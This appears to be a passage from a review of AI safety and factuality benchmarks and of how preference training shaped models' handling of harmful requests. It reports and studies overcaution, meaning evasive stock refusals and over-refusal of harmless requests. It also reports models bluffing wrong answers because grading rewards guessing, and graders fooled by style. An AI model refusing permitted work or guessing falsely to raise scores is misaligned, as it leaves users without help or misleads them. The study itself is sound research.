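XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Graders sort the replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. People wrote the prompts by hand, so it is fairly clear which ones are safe, but the set is small and mostly tests whether a model reacts to alarming words.

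OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts to catch models that comply with everything. Language models wrote the prompts by turning harmful requests into ones that only seem harmful, and other language models checked that they were safe. Automating this work makes the larger size possible, but if the checking models wrongly pass a harmful prompt, a model that correctly declines it is wrongly penalized.

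The two rates have to be read together. These four invented models show why:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Helps with everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses 70% of requests at random | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Usually tells the two kinds apart | 6% | 9% | 15% |

If a model ignores what requests are about, its harmful compliance and over-refusal rates add up to 100%. A sum below 100% shows that the model distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones. If training lowers harmful compliance from 30% to 10% and raises over-refusal from 10% to 30%, the sum stays at 40%, so the model has become more cautious but, by this simple measure, no better at telling the requests apart.

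The sum of the harmful-answer and unnecessary-refusal rates is only a rough guide because it treats both errors as equally bad, which few developers would accept for a request about explosives. It also depends on how hard the prompts are to tell apart. A model might easily separate recipes from bomb instructions but fail to separate a question about protecting a wifi network from one about attacking it. Neither rate measures the quality of a refusal. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, an evasive reply and a reply that explains the danger and suggests asking the neighbour for the password both count as refusals.

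### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and politics. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. You can, but a model trained to predict text may repeat the familiar saying that you can't. The test uses a strict, literal standard of truth.

In the written form of the test, the model answers in a sentence or two, and people judge whether the answer is truthful and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. A model that always gave this answer would be 100% truthful, just as it would be 100% harmless on red-team prompts, so the main result is usually the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

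The multiple-choice form gives the model four or five answers, only one of them true, so no human has to grade the responses. The score is the share of questions on which the model chooses the true answer. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), a study of how preference training affects several kinds of trustworthiness, used this form because judging written answers takes more labour.

Multiple-choice tests measure whether a model can recognise a true answer, which is different from writing one. A model that would say "Sydney" if asked for Australia's capital might still choose Canberra from a list. A model may also find the true option by spotting the odd one out. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, addresses this shortcut by offering one true and one false answer. Models scored much the same on the old and new versions, so the shortcut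 probably didn't inflate earlier results much. The paper still recommends the new version because future models might exploit the flaw.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that multiple-choice tests poorly match how people use language models and do not fully test knowledge. They also list defects in the question sets, including leaked questions, shortcuts, questions with no valid answer, and tests that have become too easy to tell models apart. They recommend having models write and explain their answers.

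### Right, wrong and not attempted

SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 short questions, each with a single correct answer. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third label separates false answers from replies such as "I don't know".

The three shares can be combined in several ways, as the table below shows for two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. The first three rows come from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows are calculated from those three.

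| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Not attempted | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right answers / attempted questions | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| F-score | 23.4% | 20.9% |
| Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Right minus wrong, in percentage points | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini is better on every other measure except the share of questions attempted. The F-score, proposed with SimpleQA as a single summary measure, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. It penalises both models that rarely answer and models that often answer wrongly.

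How often a model declines also varies with the test conditions. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of SimpleQA questions, while GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% in the later test. Comparing abstention rates from separate publications is therefore risky.

SimpleQA's questions were chosen because earlier GPT models often got them wrong, so an error rate of 77% does not mean that users receive false answers 77% of the time. The test also covers only short, settled facts, and a model could do well on these while inventing details in a long report.

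### AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, introduced AA-Omniscience in 2025, with 6,000 questions from areas such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the measure in the second-to-last row of the table above:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and declines to answer 10. Its accuracy is 50%. It gave a false answer to 40 of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is 80%.

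This rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It differs from the share of all answers that are false, which here is 40%. A second model that got 90 questions right and 10 wrong and declined none would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although it gave only a quarter as many false answers as the first model. A reader therefore also needs the accuracy to work out how often a model would mislead its users. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives the first model 10 points and the second 80.

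### Long answers

A biography or medical explanation may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to split such answers into short claims, then checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so a biography with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 80%.

A model can raise this score by writing less. Two safe claims, such as a person's nationality and profession, would score 100%. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a measure of coverage, in which the researchers choose K, the number of true claims that a reader would want:

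precision = supported claims / all claims checked

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K set to 20, the longer biography has a precision and recall of 0.8 and scores 0.8. The two-claim answer has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, and scores 0.18. Setting K to 2 would reverse the ranking, with the two-claim answer scoring 1 and the longer biography 0.89.

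Both methods can count a true claim as unsupported because the source omits it. They also treat all claims as equally important, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score as much as a wrong middle name. Checking claims one at a time can also miss that an answer misleads by leaving things out.

### Calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from how often it is right. The grader sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

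ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 90% | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| Low confidence | 40 | 60% | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points. In both bins the model is too confident.

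Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities or from a number it writes in its answer, and the two may differ. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. These probabilities don't directly measure whether the model sounds overconfident in conversation.

A model can have a low ECE and still give uninformative confidence scores. The model in the example got 67 of 100 questions right. If it had assigned 67% confidence to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but a user could not have used those scores to tell which answers to trust.

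Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has no calibration error, even though everything it asserts is false. A model that always answers correctly but states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet its calibration error is 100%.

### Where false answers come from

The tests that developers use to compare models may encourage false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, makes this argument in two parts, one on how false answers arise in base models and one on why later training doesn't remove them.

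The first part compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a quiz in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they appear in the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The base model can take this quiz without extra training. It calls a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

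error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − miscalibration

If the model wrongly classifies an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above the threshold, so the error will appear in its output at least that often. Each error appears in the quiz only half as often as the threshold, so these misclassified errors are at least twice as common in the model's output as in the quiz.

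The model can also misclassify a valid statement as an error because it gives the statement a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model assigns statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. When possible errors far outnumber valid statements, the valid ones can account for only a little of that probability, so most of it must go to errors.

Birthdays are a good example of arbitrary facts. Each person's birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, and their name gives no clue to the date. If the training text doesn't contain someone's birthday, the model can't recognise it. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts, a base model's rate of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should give false answers about at least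 roughly 20% of them. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

This part of the argument does not apply to "What is the capital of Australia?", because so many pages contain the answer. It also doesn't make false answers inevitable in finished chat assistants. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database combined with a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would predict text poorly, but preference training doesn't require a model to predict text well.

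### How grading rewards a guess

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score, so a model scores highest on average if it never abstains. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their accuracy therefore has reason to prefer one that always guesses.

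To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the probability that the guess is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so guessing pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. For the guess at 30% confidence:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of guessing | Score for abstaining |
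|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. Its formula gives 3, as does the later version.)

Some school examinations have penalized wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question itself should also state the penalty. Otherwise a model can't adjust its caution to the grader, and no single level of caution is best for every grader. They want these instructions in the most widely used tests because, they argue, a separate hallucination test would do little if most other tests still rewarded guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

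Preference training can create the same incentive to guess without any benchmark. Anthropic's early reward models, for instance, scored a fluent false account of US elections well above an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF, RLAIF and DPO with reducing some false answers, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### The *Nature* version and the replies

The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* included no experiments of its own on whether changing the scores would change developers' choices. Vempala, who co-wrote it, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 added a small test.

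Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models a simple way to avoid false answers. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the consistency check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, the instructions were always to guess, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers. GPT-5's score rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51. The other three models showed the same pattern. GPT-5-mini, which had scored below o4-mini on ordinary accuracy, scored slightly above it (21.8% against 20.2%) once the question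 called for a best guess. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

The experiment shows that stated penalties would make one remedy look better to developers. It doesn't show that models trained or selected under such scoring would hallucinate less in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess Canberra". OpenAI also accepted in its 2025 web article that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Any effect they have depends on developers using them to choose training methods, data or models, and Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much this happens.

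A model may invent an answer because it lacks the fact or because training rewarded it for answering anyway. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes separating them by comparing questions about real but obscure items with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but an honest answer would be different.

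*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces a questionnaire for rating how reliable a model seems, discusses the argument alongside two other explanations. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Whether this contradicts the claim that hallucinations are avoidable depends largely on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. The other explanation is preference training, since human raters tend to favour answers that agree with them. Changing how factual tests are scored would not remove the incentive to agree with raters, because that incentive comes from the raters' comparisons of answers.

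### An automatic grader that overstated a gain

TruthfulQA trained GPT-3 on human judgements to decide whether an answer was true, which made the benchmark cheaper to run. This automatic judge was right 90% to 96% of the time on answers from models that were not in its training data. InstructGPT showed that this may not be accurate enough for comparing two models.

Ouyang and colleagues based their main TruthfulQA results on human judgements because Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, pointed out that the automatic scores overstated the gains of the models trained with PPO. By human judgement, InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative slightly but significantly more often than GPT-3, except in its smallest version, which did slightly worse.

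Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the error. The judge may have misclassified InstructGPT's answers because it was trained on answers from older models, which had a different style. Suppose two models each answer truthfully 50% of the time, and the judge misclassifies 6% of each model's answers. If its mistakes on the older model cancel out, but its mistakes on the new model all mark false answers as true, the older model scores 50% and the new one 56%. The scores would show a gain that doesn't exist, even though the judge is 94% accurate for both models.

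### Testers with new instructions

In Anthropic's first RLHF tests, crowdworkers chose the less harmful answer, which could be a stock refusal. For the Constitutional AI tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the more thoughtful answer over the more evasive one when both were equally harmless.

After the change, the older model trained to be both helpful and harmless did worse, because it often gave evasive replies and lost comparisons it might have won before. The older model trained only to be helpful did better. The gap in harmlessness between them was much smaller than in Anthropic's earlier paper, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the new instructions. They had also hired workers from a different company, which may have contributed.

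The two measures of harm even gave opposite results late in training. The helpful and harmless model's Elo score fell, which would normally mean that it was becoming more harmful, but its rating on the 0-to-4 scale improved. The researchers attribute this to the model becoming more evasive, which the new instructions penalised and the scale did not.

The new instructions favoured the RLAIF models over the RLHF models, because the RLAIF models were almost never evasive. The RLHF models had been trained on human comparisons from the earlier period, when workers often rewarded evasive replies. Preferring refusals that include an explanation is reasonable, but part of the RLAIF models' lead in harmlessness Elo may reflect this change in the standard.

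### Test questions in the training data

A model may also score well on a test because its training data included the questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI noted in a footnote that it had not checked the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions.

GPT-4's TruthfulQA score could have risen because labelers corrected common misconceptions, even if the test questions weren't in its training data. That would be a real improvement. But TruthfulQA had been public since 2021, so its questions could also have entered the training data by accident. OpenAI found that this had happened with parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, and left that benchmark out of its results. Without a similar check for TruthfulQA, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new questions.

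Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, mixed five copies of mathematics and coding test questions into the early part of an extra round of pretraining on 25 billion tokens. Scores on those tests jumped, but the advantage faded as pretraining continued and could be close to zero by the end. They concluded that developers should check for contamination again after SFT and reinforcement learning.

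That experiment used only clean data for SFT and reinforcement learning, so it did not cover the case OpenAI left unchecked, in which test questions appear in the RLHF data. Those questions would enter near the end of training, with little later text to dilute their effect.

### How reliable AI graders are

Most of the current tests described here use a language model as the grader. Grading is easiest on SimpleQA, where the grader has the correct answer and only needs to check whether the reply matches it, but it can make mistakes even then. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, which further rewards bluffing by the model being tested.

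Judging harm is harder because there is usually no reference answer. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested several models that researchers use to judge whether an answer is harmful. When only the style of the answers changed, the share of harmful answers that a judge passed as safe rose by up to 24 percentage points. Text designed to deceive the judges led some of them to pass every harmful answer.

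Preference training changes style as well as content, so errors by a grader that is misled by style can look like an effect of training. If a trained model lists the same cracking tools in a gentler tone and the grader fails to mark the answer as harmful, the measured rate of harmful compliance falls. The grader's average accuracy on old answers would not reveal the problem. A better check is to have people grade samples of the model's answers from before and after training, then compare the grader's errors on the two samples.

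### Safety scores that track general ability

A model can also improve on a safety test because it has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. They collected dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into a single capability score, with the tests weighted so that the score accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety test.

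Scores on many of the safety tests, including the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, closely tracked models' capability. Scores on others, such as tests of resistance to jailbreaks, tracked it much less closely. The choice of formula could matter even within one topic. The Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, closely tracked capability, but a measure of calibration error alone did not.

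A higher TruthfulQA score means a model repeats fewer of the misconceptions tested, which benefits users whatever the reason. But if the model is also larger and newer, the higher score is weak evidence that preference training made it more truthful. Comparing a model with its own base model is more informative, because both learned from the same pretraining text. OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-4 and found a gain after RLHF. A larger base model can't explain that gain, but test questions in the RLHF data could.

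## What the training did to answers to harmful requests

Preference training makes a model's answers more like the ones the judges preferred. Depending on those preferences, the same procedure can produce a model that refuses to help with a break-in or one that helps more readily than before.

### Training for helpfulness alone

OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for InstructGPT, and the company included no separate training against harm. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction. When they told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size because it had become better at following instructions.

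In most cases, the InstructGPT models did what the user asked, even if the result could cause harm in the real world. The researchers considered this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. They also found no significant improvement over GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social stereotypes.

Anthropic trained some assistants only on helpfulness comparisons and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the helpful-only assistants were far easier to lead into harmful behaviour, while those trained on both were much less harmful and still very helpful.

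Bai and colleagues tracked this difference through training in their work on Constitutional AI. A helpful-only model's replies became more harmful as reinforcement learning went on, and its Elo score for harmlessness fell in the later stages. The researchers thought it was becoming more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons became less harmful over the same period. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts, so the prompts cannot explain the difference.

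### Why the harmless assistant became evasive

As a side effect of training on the harmlessness comparisons, many of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For instance, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. After one objectionable request, an assistant could also give stock refusals for the rest of the conversation.

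Anthropic's researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They had tracked the reward of a 52-billion-parameter policy on new prompts. Its score on red-team prompts reached the top of the range that the reward model gave to answers in the comparison data, while its score on ordinary requests stayed well inside that range and still had room to improve.

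Refusing is much easier for a policy to learn than helping. To score well on a red-team prompt, it only has to recognise the request as harmful and reply with something like "I can't answer that", whereas each request for help with a cover letter or a broken program needs a different answer.

The comparisons also contained few replies better than a stock refusal, because workers had steered each conversation towards the more harmful reply. If both replies listed password-cracking tools, the less useful list counted as the better answer. The researchers wrote that, after the first turn of a conversation, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like.

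Newly collected data did not fill this gap. Of the 44,000 red-team comparisons, 42,000 came from conversations with Anthropic's first assistant and 2,000 from a version that picked the best of several answers. Conversations with the RLHF-trained models produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but no red-team ones. The reward model was therefore trained on increasingly good examples of help, while its examples of refusal stayed much the same.

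The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", their informal name for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. If a user asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, such a model might explain that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and ask whether the user's own connection had failed. More data of the same kind would not teach this, because if a flat refusal already counts as the least harmful reply possible, no other reply can score higher.

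Anthropic recommended having workers choose the best reply instead. But in an early version of the task, some workers found it confusing to pick the less harmful reply while trying to provoke a harmful one. In the meantime, the researchers partly solved the original problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues later blamed the workers more, for rewarding evasive replies, though they thought the instruction to pick the more harmful reply might have contributed. Both explanations could be true, because a worker looking for the more harmful reply would hardly ever choose a stock refusal. Neither team tested its explanation by collecting the same comparisons again under different instructions.

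### What AI feedback changed

In the tests of Constitutional AI, crowdworkers ranked the finished 52-billion-parameter models in this order, from most to least harmful:

1. the RLHF model trained only to be helpful
2. the model after SFT on revised answers, with no reinforcement learning
3. the RLHF model trained to be helpful and harmless
4. the RLAIF models

Bai and colleagues also plotted each model's harmlessness Elo against its helpfulness Elo at successive points in training. The models trained on human feedback showed a trade-off between the two. The RLAIF models were less harmful than those models at any given level of helpfulness. When the grader reasoned in writing before choosing, the resulting model seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

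SFT on the revised answers produced the second model in the ranking, which was more helpful and more harmless than the base model but less helpful than either RLHF model. Reinforcement learning then made it significantly more harmless. That gain may not come from AI comparisons alone, because this stage also used human comparisons for helpfulness and about 965,000 extra model-written prompts.

RLAIF's lead over RLHF is harder to interpret. The RLAIF models began reinforcement learning after SFT on the revisions, whereas the RLHF models began as base models. The testers were also told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, which favoured RLAIF.

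The 0-to-4 harmfulness score avoids the second problem because it does not penalise evasive replies. By this measure too, the RLAIF models and the helpful and harmless RLHF model became steadily less harmful during training. Bai and colleagues cautioned that individual workers may have used the scale differently, which would affect the model trained to predict their ratings.

They also described the RLAIF models as "virtually never evasive", but supported this with sample replies rather than a measured rate. Lee and colleagues' later comparison of harmless replies also favoured AI labels.

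### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI published three comparisons between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5:

- GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often.
- It handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice and self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often.
- On RealToxicityPrompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

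These figures compare two systems that differed in several ways, any of which could account for part of the improvement. GPT-4 was a more capable model to begin with. OpenAI had also added safety-related prompts to its RLHF, written extra SFT examples, used training data from some of the more than 50 experts who tested the model, and introduced a second source of reward from graders with written rules. OpenAI had used RLHF on its earlier GPT models too, so the comparison does not show how a model with RLHF differs from one without it.

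OpenAI's account suggests that RLHF without these additions was not enough. After RLHF, its models could still give advice on committing crimes, and could also refuse innocent requests. The company thought both problems could arise when its instructions to labelers were not specific enough. An early version of GPT-4 gave a general overview of the steps when asked how to create a bomb, while the later version declined.

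OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* compares an early version of GPT-4, fine-tuned to follow instructions, with the released version, which was much safer in most cases. This is better evidence that the later training helped than a comparison between different models would be, but it still combines the effects of all the safety measures.

### How much safety data Llama 2 needed

Meta collected its harmlessness comparisons in the opposite way to Anthropic. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt meant to draw an unsafe answer and then chose the safest of several replies. Under Meta's guidelines, a good reply should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and then offer further information where possible.

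Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, because one answer can deserve very different scores on the two. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

Safety training began with SFT on examples of safe answers. Meta collected only a few thousand of these before switching to RLHF, because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the ones annotators wrote. The last step was context distillation, in which Meta had the model answer harmful requests with an added instruction to be safe, then trained it to give those answers without the instruction.

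On ToxiGen, a test of hateful text about different groups of people, 24.60% of the largest base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the finished chat model. The smaller models showed similar drops. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the later training must have caused the drop, but the figures don't show how much came from RLHF and how much from SFT and context distillation.

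Meta tested the effect of safety RLHF by comparing two versions of the chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts during RLHF and one trained without them. The version trained with adversarial prompts received higher scores from the safety reward model and gave far fewer answers that scored close to zero. The two versions' helpfulness scores were nearly the same.

In a second experiment, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. The average safety score rose sharply with more safety data, the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, and the average helpfulness score stayed level. Meta suggested that helpfulness didn't fall because there was already so much helpfulness data.

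The averages hide some large changes in individual answers. One test prompt asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes to use at a comedy roast:

| Safety data used | Reply | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Insults, with a warning not to hurt anyone | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Insults, with a similar warning | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | A refusal, followed by milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
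| 50% | A refusal that suggests other kinds of humour | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | Much the same refusal | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Almost all of the gain in safety came between 10% and 25% of the samples (about 10,000 to 25,000). After that, this answer became less helpful without becoming safer. Meta presented the example as a model learning not to write offensive content, though a comedian might consider the refusal unnecessary.

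Meta cites the SFT training procedure for this experiment, applied to the base model for two passes through the data, although it describes the experiment as varying the data in the RLHF stage. The results therefore show the effect of adding safety data but provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

In both experiments, Meta scored the answers with its own reward models, so the high marks are weaker evidence of safety. Alibaba's Qwen team later guarded against this problem in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for safety with reinforcement learning, but kept Qwen3Guard, the team's own safety classifier, out of the safety test. A much larger Qwen model and a separate classifier, WildGuard, judged the answers. The team also measured refusals on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones.

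Meta did use human judges for its overall safety results. Three annotators rated each answer to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them found it unsafe. Falcon, an open model from another developer, did well on single prompts partly because it usually wrote only a sentence or two. Such short answers rarely contained anything dangerous, but they were also less helpful.

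How much safety data a model needs depends on its size. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. The smaller model was also worse at avoiding both unsafe answers and false refusals. This matches Anthropic's finding that larger reward models handled mixed data better.

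None of this training makes a model immune to deliberate attempts to get around its rules. About once every two hours, expert testers still found a prompt that made Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model break its rules, even after several rounds of improvement.

### Separate scores for help and harm

With Meta's two reward models, a developer still has to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed setting a limit on harm and letting the training adjust the balance. Crowdworkers first judged whether each answer was safe, meaning it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

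The researchers, at Peking University, trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. In the formula below, C is an answer's cost, and s is +1 if workers labelled the answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe:

loss = −log sigmoid(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log sigmoid(s × C(more harmful)) − log sigmoid(s × C(less harmful))

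The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This makes zero the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which comparisons alone cannot establish. If one reply to the wifi request lists five cracking tools and another lists two, the first should get a higher cost, but both costs should be positive.

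The policy then has to solve a constrained problem:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer can raise d to demand a larger safety margin. To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), which sets the price of harm. In effect, each answer earns

reward − λ × cost

and training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero, and helpfulness counts for more.

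Suppose the list of tools has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −1:

| λ | List of tools | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 |

When λ is 0.5, training favours the list. If the policy then gives the list too often, the average cost exceeds the limit, and λ rises until the refusal scores higher.

The limit applies only to the average cost. With d at zero, a policy that gave nine refusals and one list of tools would satisfy the limit, with an average cost of −0.7. The researchers would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but judged this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

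"Safe RLHF" started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model with basic chat training, and used three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round on, the data included prompts from the team's own red-teaming. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the starting model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, the final model gained 238 Elo points in harmlessness and 364 in helpfulness, equivalent to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons with the starting model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 268 points in harmlessness and 245 in helpfulness.

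The whole fall in harmful answers cannot be attributed to the multiplier, because the starting model had a lot of room to improve and each round added new comparisons as well as more training. Dai and colleagues therefore ran several narrower tests.

In one comparison, the paper "Safe RLHF" tests ordinary RLHF by training a model on the first round's answers, relabelled with a single overall preference. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Workers agreed with one another on 61.65% of comparisons when they had to judge helpfulness and safety together, against 69.00% for helpfulness alone and 66.53% for safety alone. Part of Safe RLHF's benefit may therefore come from asking people clearer questions.

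In another test, the researchers replaced the changing λ with a fixed weight on cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced safety, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still did worse than Safe RLHF on the researchers' evaluation prompts. Safe RLHF also reduced harm much more than a version that used a plain safety classifier in place of the cost model.

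### Comparisons after examples of refusals

A developer can also teach refusals by SFT, which is simpler. The reports on GPT-4 and Llama 2 don't establish whether training on comparisons afterward adds anything. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested the two stages separately, mostly using DPO for the second.

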